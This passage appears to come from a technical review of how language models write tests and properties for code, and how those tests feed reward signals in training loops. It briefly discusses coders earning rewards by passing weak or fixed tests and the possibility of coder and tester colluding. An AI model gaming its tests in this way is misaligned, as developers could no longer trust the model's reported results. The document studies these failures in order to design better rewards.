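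He, Chen and colleagues also tried different testers, and took the steady gains as evidence that the method does not depend on biases shared by the coder and tester. The DeepSeek coder solved 76.5 percent of problems with its own properties, 76.1 percent with a Qwen3 tester's and 74.9 percent with those of a weaker Qwen2.5 tester. The Qwen2.5 coder solved 40.0 percent with its own properties and 42.7 percent with DeepSeek's. These results could mean that properties already avoid most shared errors, but they would look much the same if the different models misread problems in the same way. Switching to a different tester helped only when the new tester was more capable, as in Chen and colleagues' study of software repairs.

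### Properties from several models

Holloway, Wang and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, used model-written properties to recheck programs that had passed the unit tests of two standard Python benchmarks. Depending on the setup, between 2.8 and 15.3 percent of the passing programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 failed a property. On one of the benchmarks, 3.6 to 7.4 percent of programs failed a property even though they had also passed a held-out set of tests, so properties flag some programs that a fairly thorough set of examples misses.

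If a model wrote properties that were easier for its own programs to pass, these rates would depend on which model wrote the properties. The researchers checked this by rotating the models through that role and concluded that self-bias did not explain the results. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a single model. But the rotation cannot detect a misreading that all the models share, because a program that contains it would pass every model's properties.

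A failure can also mean that the property or the benchmark is wrong. When the researchers examined failures by hand, 26 percent exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Systems that filter tests with a reference solution, as many training loops do, would have discarded those correct properties.

### Weak properties and missed inputs

The simplest way for a set of properties to fail is by leaving out a constraint. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) tested programs written by the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama, and the extracted properties missed 9 to 13 percent of the constraints. If the coder misread the missing constraint, the program passes the tests despite the error.

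*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a system that strengthens weak properties. One of its agents writes counter-implementations, wrong programs that still satisfy a property. For the counting task, a tester might propose that the count must lie between 0 and the length of the list. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this, so the property needs tightening. PROBE raised the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests detect, by 9.79 percent over earlier methods. Developers of widely used software libraries also confirmed 45 previously unknown bugs that it found.

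Hardening a property this way makes it stricter, but the agent has to identify the faulty programs correctly. As with ZeroCoder's mutants, an agent that misreads "at most" as "below" would treat the correct program as faulty and tighten the property until that program failed.

PBT-Bench measures whether models can find both the right rule and an input that breaks it. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, designed so that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them. An agent had to work out from the documentation how the library should behave, then write a generator that produced inputs that triggered the bugs. When the prompt asked for property-based tests, models found between 42.1 and 83.4 percent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 percent with that prompt, but with an open-ended prompt it tended to stop after exposing one bug.

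The hardest bugs differed from model to model. The best combination of model and prompt reliably found about 87 percent of the bugs, while all 16 combinations (eight models with two prompts each) together found all but two. This is better evidence for using several testers than the swaps in the Property-Generated Solver, at least for finding inputs. But running 16 testers takes a lot of compute, and the score credits any test that exposes a bug without penalizing tests that reject correct code. The bugs were also planted, so none was a misreading the tester's own model made while writing the program.

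### Invented requirements and false alarms

Testers also make up rules. Naziri and colleagues count a failure as a false alarm if the input was invalid or if the program was never required to satisfy the property. For the counting task, a tester might decide that an empty list should raise an error, although returning 0 is also sensible. Sometimes the invented rule comes from choosing one reading of the task over another. If the task is to list the prime factors of 12, the rule that the factors must multiply to 12 accepts 2, 2, 3 and rejects 2, 3, even though 2, 3 is the correct answer if the customer wanted each factor once.

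A false rule does more damage than a false expected value if the generator applies it to hundreds of inputs, because a correct program will almost certainly break it on at least one of them. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, had three models write 3,475 metamorphic relations for open-source libraries and judged 77.3 percent of them applicable. A training loop that required programs to pass five relations of that quality per task would reward only 28 percent of correct programs, assuming that the inapplicable relations were distributed at random and always rejected correct code. Turning the relations into tests introduced more errors. Of the 12,351 test programs the models built from them, 50.4 percent were valid.

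*Agentic Property-Based Testing* tries to reduce false alarms by having an agent review the failures it finds before it reports a bug. According to Naziri and colleagues, the agent reported 984 likely bugs in 100 Python packages, and its developers judged 28 of a sample of 50 to be real. The sample came from the 80 percent of reports that a language model had ranked highest. Most of the code in mature packages is correct, so even a low rate of bad rules produces many false alarms for each real bug. There should be fewer false alarms per real bug in a model's first attempts at a program, because many of those attempts are wrong.

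Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected three and had not yet responded to the rest. The researchers had selected which failures to report, so the low rejection rate does not show how often the unfiltered tests were wrong. The documentation stated the property behind 78 percent of the tests, which may also have kept rejections low. A model can misread documentation too, but it has to infer less when the rule is already written down.

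The usual ways of removing false alarms can bring back the shared misreading. *PROGRESS* (2026) discards any property that the existing program already fails, because the property may be invalid. That makes sense for finding new faults in a working program, but in a training loop the program itself is in doubt, and the filter would remove the properties that expose its misreading. Rewriting a property until the program passes has a similar effect. *PropGen* (2026), which tests mobile apps, warns that adapting a property to a single failure can make it drift from the intended behavior. After a person confirms a false alarm, it therefore returns to the recorded behavior from which it inferred the property and changes only the faulty part.

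A cautious generator can also fail to expose the misreading. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* instructs its agent to prefer missing some valid inputs over drawing invalid ones. A tester that is unsure whether a price of exactly n counts might leave such prices out, even though only they separate the readings.

### Relations with a proof behind them

Optimization is an unusual case because mathematics guarantees that certain relations hold. An optimization model describes a planning problem, such as how to deliver goods at the lowest cost with a limited number of vans, in a form a solver can process. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, start from each number's role in the task description, such as capacity, requirement or cost. The role determines how changing the number must affect the best plan. Raising a capacity can never make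 the best plan worse. If all requirements drop to zero, a plan that only has to meet them should cost nothing.

Li and Hai prove that a model that uses every number in its stated role passes all of their tests. In their experiments, the tests flagged 0.0 percent of faithful models. An earlier kind of test flagged 54.9 percent of the same models because it required the result to change noticeably whenever a number changed. Many correct models don't meet that requirement. For example, if the best plan uses 150 of 200 available hours, adding more hours doesn't change the result.

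The tests detected 56.1 percent of the main types of error, and Li and Hai prove that the tests cannot detect some errors. They miss a wrong limit if it doesn't affect the best plan in any of the cases tried. Some of the tests can also miss boundary misreadings. Suppose a model reads "at most 200" as "below 200" and caps a whole number of items at 199. Raising the limit still never makes the plan worse, so the model passes the test of direction.

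The proof also takes the roles as given, so it rules out false relations between roles and outcomes but doesn't establish that the roles match the text. In the experiments with known correct models, the roles came from existing annotations, whereas in practice a language model extracts them. When Li and Hai examined generated optimization models that had the right optimal value but failed a test, only 23.2 percent of the flags pointed to real structural defects, and many of the others came from extraction mistakes. A language model that mistakes a limit for a minimum requirement could do so both when it extracts the roles and when it writes the optimization model, and the tests would then miss the error.

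### What training has shown

Most of this evidence comes from checking or repairing finished programs. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does use training, but only for the tester, not the coder. The tester receives a task and a program that may be faulty, and writes code that generates inputs and checks the outputs. That code can check an output against a rule, the output of a simple reference program, or a fixed expected value.

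A tester earns a reward of 1 if a trusted solution passes its tests and the faulty program fails them. It earns 0.1 if its inputs are valid and make the two programs behave differently but its checker gives the wrong verdict, and 0 otherwise. This discourages the tester from copying the faulty program's behavior, since the trusted solution would then fail. It also corrects the tester's misreadings if the trusted solution is right and the inputs give different results under the correct and mistaken readings.

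The table compares testers that wrote checking code with testers that wrote only inputs and expected outputs. The trained testers had 4 billion parameters, and the untrained one had 32 billion. "Caught" is the share of attempts in which the faulty program failed and the trusted solution passed, and "false alarm" is the share in which the trusted solution failed.

| Tester | LiveCodeBench: caught | LiveCodeBench: false alarm | Codeforces: caught | Codeforces: false alarm |
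|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, expected outputs | 54.8% | 5.1% | 67.1% | 21.6% |
| Untrained, checking code | 55.1% | 15.5% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Trained, expected outputs | 65.1% | 9.9% | 72.2% | 21.0% |
| Trained, checking code | 69.9% | 9.5% | 74.4% | 19.1% |

Before training, checking code raised more false alarms than expected outputs did, which counts against the idea that rules are naturally easier to get right. Part of the difference is because Liu and colleagues allowed the untrained model five tests per attempt with checking code and only one with expected outputs, the number that worked best for each. After training, checking code was slightly better on both measures. It also handled larger numbers of tests much better.

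The checker remained the weak point on harder bugs. When the faulty programs came from a stronger model that was absent from the tester's training, the tester found an input that exposed the bug in 67.3 percent of attempts on Codeforces problems, but it gave the right verdicts on both programs in only 37.9 percent. Rules account for only part of these results, because the tester often wrote a reference program on easy problems and relied more on fixed expected outputs on difficult ones.

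Liu and colleagues then used the trained tester to choose among eight programs written by Qwen3-32B. This raised the share of problems solved from 63.5 to 69.5 percent, while the tester trained to write expected outputs raised it to 67.5 percent. They did not use the tester's verdicts to train a coder, and they leave reducing the need for trusted solutions to future work.

Two other projects reward the coder itself. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) tests optimization models for vehicle routing by inserting ready-made routes. The model must accept a route plan that obeys all the rules and reject plans that each break one. Li and Hai note that its developers reuse this test as a training reward. The test can expose a misread rule if it includes a plan that is allowed under one reading and forbidden under the other, and whoever labeled that plan read the rule correctly.

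*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to use 12 unfamiliar software libraries. A program earned a small reward for running, 0.7 for returning the right type of output, and 1.0 for passing property-based tests. The system generated those tests from the libraries' type annotations and source code. They checked, for example, whether the output has the right shape and whether the same input always gives the same output.

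Rewards of this kind can substantially improve a model. The untrained model solved 21.4 percent of 132 tasks from the libraries' tutorials, scored by comparing its outputs with those of the tutorials' code. After training on this reward alone, it solved 43.6 percent. Kadam's full method, which adds a curriculum and rewards for concise code, reached 51.8 percent. The reward also gave credit for code that merely ran, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the property-based tests.

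These tests do not come from the task description, so they cannot contain a misreading of it, but they also rarely expose one. Both versions of the counting program, for example, return a whole number and give the same answer every time. Among passing programs from training with this reward alone and with the full method, Kadam found that 91.2 percent matched the reference outputs. The figure was 76.6 percent for complete programs, as opposed to single calls or short sequences.

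## How far can a few human-written tests anchor the loop?

Properties and second models still rely on a model's interpretation of the task. A person can settle what the task means with a single test. For example, if the task is to count the prices that are at most 5, the test can give the list 3, 5, 5, 8 and expect 3. Several training systems therefore combine model-written tests with a few trusted tests or a trusted solution. How well this works depends on whether the trusted tests include an input that exposes a misreading of the task, and on how much weight the loop gives them.

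### A table with trusted columns

CURE, the training loop of Wang and colleagues, uses one model as both coder and tester. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the dataset supplies ground-truth tests, whose expected results come from a person or a trusted human-written solution. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. The method needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it does need the ground-truth tests.

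The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests its program passes. Model-written tests don't affect it. CURE also uses the ground-truth tests to label each program correct if it passes all of them and wrong otherwise. These labels determine the tester's reward. If every program labeled correct passes a model-written test, that test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any program labeled correct fails the test, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it.

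Suppose one of eight programs implements "at most" correctly, the other seven implement a misreading of it, and the ground-truth test expects 3 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8. The seven fail that test, so CURE labels them wrong. A model-written test that expects 1 for the same list fails the correct program and passes the seven wrong ones, so it scores −7. One that expects 3 does the reverse and scores +7. Without the ground-truth test, a loop like ZeroCoder could have rewarded the seven wrong programs instead.

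Now suppose the ground-truth test uses the list 3, 4, 8, for which both readings give 2. All eight programs pass and earn the same reward, so the coder learns nothing from the task. The misreading remains, but at least training doesn't reinforce it.

The tester is less well protected. Suppose seven programs share the misreading and the eighth has a bug that skips the first price. The ground-truth test on 3, 4, 8 catches only the bug, so CURE labels the other seven programs correct. Those seven pass a model-written test that expects 1 for 3, 5, 5, 8, and the buggy program fails it, so the test earns a point. A test that expects 3 earns nothing. Training would then teach the tester the misreading, even though the task came with a correct human-written test.

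### The expected gap between a correct and a wrong program

Wang and colleagues derived the tester's reward from a common way of choosing among finished programs, which is to pick the one that passes the most model-written tests. This works if correct programs tend to outscore wrong ones. Their analysis uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that a model-written test is correct.
- p01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
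- p00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

A correct program passes every correct test and, by assumption, fails every wrong one.

Take one correct program, one wrong program and one test. With probability p_u the test is correct, so the correct program passes. It gains a point on the wrong program if the wrong program fails, which happens with probability 1 − p01. With probability 1 − p_u the test is wrong, so the correct program fails. It then loses a point to the wrong program if the wrong program passes, which happens with probability p00. Otherwise the two programs tie. The expected gap per test is therefore

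μ = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

A shared misreading raises p00, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Suppose that 40 percent of the tests are correct and that the wrong program passes 10 percent of those. If the errors in the wrong tests are unrelated to the program's error, the program might pass 10 percent of the wrong tests too, so μ = 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30. If the program and the tests share a misreading, it might pass 90 percent of the wrong tests, so μ = 0.36 − 0.54 = −0.18. The tests are equally accurate in both cases, but with 16 tests the correct program outscores the wrong one about 97 percent of the time in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

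Tasks with yes-or-no answers also raise p00, because there is only one wrong answer to agree on. Wang and colleagues list these tasks, along with ambiguous tasks and inaccurate tests, as cases where selection by generated tests can fail.

Wang and colleagues measured p01 and p00 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on the reward derived from μ gave a p01 of 36.5 percent and a p00 of 9.1 percent. A simpler reward, which gave a score of 1 to any test that all correct programs passed, produced higher rates of 42.2 and 14.7 percent. At the lower rates, μ is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is correct, which helps explain why tests that are often wrong can still be used to choose good programs.

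But 9.1 percent is an average, so every wrong program could be passing about 9 percent of the wrong tests, or about a tenth of wrong programs could be passing nearly all of them. If a wrong program passes every wrong test, more than 61 percent of the tests must be correct for μ to be positive.

### When more tests make selection worse

Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, the chance that a correct program outscores a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows, and is at least

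1 − exp(−μ²m/8)

The proof assumes that the tests are independent draws with the same μ. This is reasonable for a single task, where the programs are fixed and the model writes each test separately. But μ varies from task to task, as θ does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Where μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely. In the example with μ = −0.18, increasing the number of tests from 16 to 160 lowers the correct program's chance of winning from 18 percent to less than 1 percent.

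Averages across tasks can hide this. Suppose, in the running illustration, that the wrong program contains the misreading and every test uses a distinguishing input. The tester misreads the tempting 10 percent of tasks nine times out of ten, so μ is −0.80 on those tasks. It is 0.98 on the others, and the average is 0.80. A developer who saw only the average would expect extra tests to make selection almost perfect, but on the tempting tasks extra tests would make selecting the wrong program more likely.

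*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, which calls its method TCS, has a similar bound. With N candidate programs and K independent tests, the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

Here α is the share of tests with wrong expected values. For each wrong program, some share of the tests has a correct expected value that the program fails to produce, and δ is the smallest such share. The bound requires δ to exceed α. This is equivalent to requiring CURE's μ to be positive when p00 is 1, the worst possible shared misreading. But δ can exceed α only if more than half of the tests are correct, and on the tempting tasks in the illustration only a tenth are.

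### What CURE's training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained three models on about 4,500 fairly easy contest problems. The table gives averages over five benchmarks before and after training. The "selected program" is whichever of 16 programs passed the most of 16 model-written tests.

| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs | Correct selected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
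| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with long reasoning | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests improved much more than the programs. Some of the tests' improvement may come from easier inputs. The tester is prompted to start with an input it can reliably handle, and to redesign the input if it is unsure of the output. It could follow this advice by leaving out prices of exactly 5 if it is unsure whether they count. Its tests would then be more accurate but less likely to expose the misreading.

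The accuracy figures also depend partly on another model. On three of the five benchmarks, Wang and colleagues checked the generated tests against programs that had passed all the ground-truth tests. QwQ-32B, also from the Qwen family, wrote those programs. If one of them was based on a misreading of the problem that the ground-truth tests didn't catch, a generated test with the same misreading would count as correct.

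They then used tests from the trained 4-billion-parameter tester, with no ground-truth tests, to reward a 14-billion-parameter coder. The coder improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests. This suggests that people may need to write tests only for the tasks that train the tester, which would make the method much cheaper. But the comparison covers only overall accuracy, and if the tester still misreads some tasks, those errors would now directly affect the coder's reward.

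### Where other systems get their answers

A system can depend on human tests at some stages and not others. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) recommend recording separately what information a test generator gets during training, when it writes tests, and when researchers evaluate it. For example, a generator that sees only a task description when it writes tests may have needed a reference program throughout its training.

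*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, which trains a coder and a tester as separate models. UTRL needs no ground-truth tests, but it needs a reference solution for each of its 15,249 training tasks. It discards every generated test that the reference solution fails and treats the rest as valid. The tester gets one reward for the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test, and another for the share of its own tests that are valid. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests it passes.

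Code-A1, by Wang and colleagues (a different group from CURE's), corrects such tests instead of discarding them. This matters when the tester and the program misread the problem in the same way. Suppose the tester picks the list 3, 5, 5, 8 and expects 1. UTRL drops the test, and the program may then pass all the remaining tests. Code-A1 keeps the list but changes the expected answer to 3, so the program fails.

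TCS uses a reference solution and the dataset's own tests. Its developers started with 25,433 contest problems and discarded any with fewer than 50 tests, no submitted solutions, or no solution that passed every test, which left 6,318. Only the dataset's tests determine the coder's reward, so during training, a tester that misreads a problem cannot directly reward a program based on the same misreading. Generated tests train the tester and later help choose among finished programs.

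TCS's developers compared it with a baseline modeled on Sol-Ver, a self-play method for improving a model's programs and tests together. For the baseline, they fine-tuned the model on a fixed set of programs and tests that a larger model had written and that they had checked against trusted tests and solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.4 percent of problems in a single attempt before training, 18.9 percent after the baseline training, and 24.1 percent after TCS. Both methods relied on trusted answers, so the difference reflects how the model learned from them.

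Another approach uses models to generate only the test inputs and takes the outputs from human-written solutions. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a model write some inputs directly, along with programs to generate larger or more awkward ones. They ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem on these inputs and accepted the outputs when two solutions agreed on more than 90 percent of them. Coding contests have plenty of human solutions, and the resulting dataset covers 26,600 problems.

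The model never supplies an expected value here, but how it interprets the problem can still affect the tests. It writes a validator to discard illegal inputs. If the validator wrongly rejects empty lists, for example, the test on the empty list is lost. For about a quarter of the problems, the model also writes the function that decides whether two different-looking outputs are equivalent. If that function wrongly ignores order, the tests will accept answers in the wrong order.

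| System | Trusted material for each task | What determines the coder's reward | What happens to a wrong expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Ground-truth tests | Ground-truth tests | It can cost the tester points |
| UTRL | A reference solution | Valid model-written tests | The system discards the test |
| Code-A1 | A reference solution | Corrected model-written tests | The system corrects it |
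| TCS | A reference solution and at least 50 tests | The dataset's tests | The tester earns nothing for it |
| HARDTESTGEN | Up to eight human solutions | Model-written inputs with outputs from human solutions | Models write none |

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that one reference solution can replace most of a human test suite. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen coder solved 15.3 percent of 945 contest problems when trained with UTRL and 15.9 percent when trained on the dataset's own tests. With tests by GPT-4o, a stronger model, its accuracy leveled off below 12 percent. UTRL's tester also adapted to the coder's mistakes, so the reference solution may not account for all of UTRL's advantage over GPT-4o's tests.

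The UTRL paper also compared its tester with CURE's, training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 4,500 tasks. When the tests were used to choose among 32 programs by Qwen3-8B, the chosen program was correct 14.1 percent of the time with UTRL's tester and 9.7 percent with CURE's. The difference may be partly because a reference solution can check any input the tester generates, whereas ground-truth tests cover only their own inputs. But UTRL also trains its tester to write a whole set of tests, while CURE trains its tester to write one at a time.

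### Do opposed rewards remove misreadings?

Code-A1's opposed rewards prevent collusion but not misreadings, and without a trusted solution they could make misreadings worse. Suppose all eight programs implement "at most 5" correctly, but the tester writes a test with an expected value of 1 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8. Every program fails the test, and the tester is rewarded for those failures. Opposed rewards alone would therefore encourage wrong expected values. In Code-A1, the reference solution corrects the expected value to 3, so the programs pass and the tester gains nothing from the mistake.

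In an experiment with the smallest model, the coder depended little on the tester's own answers. When the tester wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every output, the coder averaged 56.6 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for the full method. Hiding the coder's program from the tester lowered the score more, to 55.0 percent. So the tester helped mainly by finding inputs that broke particular programs. Its own answers remained unreliable. Training raised the largest tester's accuracy on a separate test-writing benchmark only from 28 to 37 percent.

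Those inputs can catch faults that the trusted tests miss. One task was to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target, and its description explicitly ruled out duplicates. A program passed all eight of the dataset's trusted tests but sometimes reported the same triplet twice. After training, the tester proposed the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which exposes the fault.

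It is also unclear how much of Code-A1's answer key people wrote. The paper calls the dataset's tests human-annotated, but the tests and reference solutions come from KodCode-V1, whose title describes it as synthetic. If a model wrote a reference solution, that solution could contain the same misreading of the problem as the coder's and tester's, and Code-A1 would change a right answer to match it.

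### How few tests are enough?

Suppose each trusted test has probability d of using an input that exposes a given misreading. If the tests are independent, the chance that all k of them miss it is

(1 − d)ᵏ

With five tests, this is 59 percent when d is 0.1 and 3 percent when d is 0.5. Reducing it below 5 percent takes 29 tests in the first case and five in the second.

An average value of d can be misleading, because some misreadings are much easier to expose than others. If half of them have a d of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5, but five tests miss 30 percent of misreadings, compared with 3 percent if every misreading had a d of 0.5. Tests by one person may also resemble each other, because somebody who doesn't think of a boundary case when writing the first test may not think of it for the next four.

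The table applies this to the running illustration, in which the coder and tester each misread 9.9 percent of tasks and misreadings are the only errors. It assumes that the human tests are correct and that a program must pass every test to earn the reward.

| Tests that determine the reward | Accepted programs that are wrong | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tests | 8.4% | 2.0% |
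| Five human tests, d = 0.1 | 6.1% | 0% |
| Five human tests, d = 0.1, plus the model's own | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Five human tests, d = 0.5 | 0.3% | 0% |

Even five poorly aimed human tests do better than the model's own tests on both measures, though not by much. Adding the model's tests to them catches a few more misreadings but also brings back the false alarms. This illustration leaves out ordinary bugs, which a developer would also want the model's tests to catch.

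Wang and colleagues' experiments with CURE varied the training method and the tester's reward but not the number of ground-truth tests. The nearest evidence comes from TCS, whose developers used 16 model-written tests to choose among 16 finished programs, with and without first discarding every program that failed one trusted test. The table gives the share of 1,000 contest problems solved each way.

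| Model | One attempt | Model-written tests only | One trusted test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 5.6% | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| 7 billion, before training | 14.4% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| 1.5 billion, after TCS | 12.3% | 20.5% | 25.2% |
| 7 billion, after TCS | 24.1% | 35.4% | 39.4% |

Before training, adding one trusted test helped more than all 16 model-written tests had. The advantage shrank as the tester improved. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.0 percent of problems with its own tests, 46.0 percent with the public tests alone and 46.2 percent with both. These gains cover every kind of error, and a single ordinary test probably catches broken programs more reliably than subtle misreadings.

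The trusted test was so effective partly because it had a veto. If it had counted as one more vote, a majority of misread tests could have overruled it. CURE avoids this problem by basing the coder's reward only on ground-truth tests.

### Using examples to filter model-written tests

A few trusted examples can also check a model's rules, which then check its tests. The Property-Generated Solver filters its properties this way. *DeCon* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on expected values using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks whose descriptions contain an average of 2.87 worked examples. A model proposed postconditions, rules that the output must satisfy, and DeCon discarded any rule that an example violated. It then removed every model-written assertion that broke a remaining rule.

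The examples eliminated most of the wrong rules, 539 of GPT-3.5's 671 and 194 of GPT-4's 275. The next table shows what happened to about 175,000 assertions from four older models, roughly 112,000 of them wrong.

| Rules written by | Examples used to filter rules? | Wrong assertions removed | Correct assertions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 70% | 10% |
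| GPT-4 | No | 89% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 72% | 6% |

Without the examples, the rules removed more wrong assertions but also a large share of the correct ones. The examples therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. In a training loop, that would mean rewarding many more correct programs.

More than a quarter of the wrong assertions survived. Some probably survived because the rules were too weak to exclude them, but a misreading shared by the rules and the assertions would also let wrong assertions through. For example, a misread rule such as "count only prices below n", if no example contradicts it, removes the correct assertion that 3, 5, 5, 8 gives 3 and keeps the wrong one that expects 1.

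When Yu and colleagues used the filtered assertions to choose among finished programs, the share of tasks solved rose by 3.2 percentage points with GPT-3.5's rules and 4.4 with GPT-4's. They did not train a model on the filtered tests. Newer models write better assertions, so filtering would probably help them less.

### Weak tests and wrong tests

Training on a small, fixed set of tests rewards any program that passes them, including one that works only on those inputs. The risk is greatest when the tests are also the examples in the task description, because the coder can see the answers. TCS guards against a related shortcut by giving the tester no reward for copying an example.

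The tests in existing datasets let through many faulty programs. He, Choi and colleagues report that 60 percent of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of coding problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46 percent of passing programs are logically correct but too slow for the contests' own tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that less varied tests let through more faulty programs, which then earned undeserved rewards.

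It is harder to tell how much a coder overfits to fixed tests during training. In Code-A1's experiments, coders trained on tests that kept adapting to their mistakes scored only 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than coders trained on the dataset's fixed tests. If the coders had badly overfitted to the fixed tests, adaptive tests should have helped more. But the benchmarks may miss some of the faults that the fixed tests miss, which would hide some of the overfitting.

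Human tests can also be wrong. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) used a version of MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, from which MBPP's creators had removed ambiguous descriptions and broken tests by hand. Such mistakes are especially harmful in tests that have a veto. If the ground-truth test itself expects 1 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8, CURE labels the misread programs correct and trains both coder and tester to misread the task.

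Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, show how much work it can take to find such errors. They started with 12,275 contest problems, reran the human solutions to check the dataset's correctness labels, and added new tests on which the human solutions agreed. When a supposedly correct solution failed a new test, either the test or the label could be wrong, or the problem might be unsuitable for automatic testing. They kept 2,723 problems, or 22 percent, although they removed some for other reasons, such as having too few correct solutions.

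Adding more human tests therefore takes more labor and also causes more correct programs to be rejected. If 1 percent of expected values are wrong and a program must pass every test, five tests reject 5 percent of correct programs, while 50 tests reject 39 percent. Those 50 tests might still miss the misreading unless someone deliberately places one at the boundary.

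## Can a task's possible readings be listed and told apart?

People test a boundary only if they suspect that it matters. A model's own programs can give them reason to suspect this, because programs based on different readings of the task give different outputs on some input. Once a system has found such an input, a person only has to say which output is right.

### Grouping programs by what they do

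The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes several programs, often 20, from the same task description.
2. The model also generates inputs, and the system runs every program on all of them.
3. The system groups together the programs whose outputs match on every input, and treats each group as a candidate reading.
4. It picks a distinguishing input, on which the groups give different outputs.
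5. An outside source, such as a person or a worked example in the description, supplies the right output, which rules out every group that gives a different one.

For example, "count the prices between 3 and 5" has four possible readings, depending on whether each endpoint is included. The table shows the answer under each reading for three lists.

| Endpoints that count | 3, 5, 5, 8 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 8 |
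|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The list 3, 5, 5, 8 separates all four readings, so one answer from a person is enough to identify the intended one. If all the generated inputs were like the list 4, 8, which separates none of the readings, the system would put every program in one group and treat the task as clear.

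Majority voting over samples can use the same groups, but it picks the largest one. Here the groups are used only to produce a question, so a reading that 2 of 20 programs share can still turn out to be right.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the programs are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. Using natural logarithms, 20 programs in a single group have an entropy of 0, while groups of 12, 6 and 2 have an entropy of 0.90. The measure can't distinguish a second reading from a bug. If 19 programs agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.20 whether the odd program excluded an endpoint on purpose or skipped the first price by mistake.

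Two early systems turned such disagreements into questions. TiCoder (Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) used tests to find out what the user wanted. ClarifyGPT (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) classified a description as ambiguous whenever its entropy was above zero, then had the model write clarifying questions about the differences between the programs. Asking about a test is useful for training because a question like "Should 3, 5, 5, 8 give 3?" is easy to answer, and the answer can be used directly as a trusted test.

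### Repairing the description

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, which tries to remove ambiguity in problem descriptions without asking anyone. Its outside source is the worked examples that many descriptions already contain. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), describes the method.

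SpecFix samples 20 programs, groups them by their outputs, and records the share of worked examples that each group passes. If all the programs fall into one group and pass every example, it leaves the description unchanged. Otherwise it selects the largest group that passes every example. If no group does, it takes a program from the largest group and has the model repair it until it passes.

SpecFix then gives the model the selected program, the rejected ones, and their outputs. The model looks for the words that allowed both behaviors and slightly changes the description so that only the selected behavior fits. SpecFix samples programs from the new wording to check that they agree better with the examples and with one another, and it repeats the process up to three times.

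One task was to write an encoder that "swaps case of all letters, replaces all vowels" with the letter two places ahead. Of 20 programs by DeepSeek-V3, 18 swapped the case of the consonants only, while the other two swapped the case of the vowels as well as replacing them. A majority vote would have picked the wrong reading, but only those two programs matched the example in the description, in which "test" becomes "TGST". SpecFix split the sentence in two and began the second part with "Additionally", after which all the sampled programs were correct. Jia and colleagues also tried a version of ClarifyGPT in which the model answered its own questions from the examples. Four of its five questions were irrelevant, and the share of correct programs fell from 10 percent to zero.

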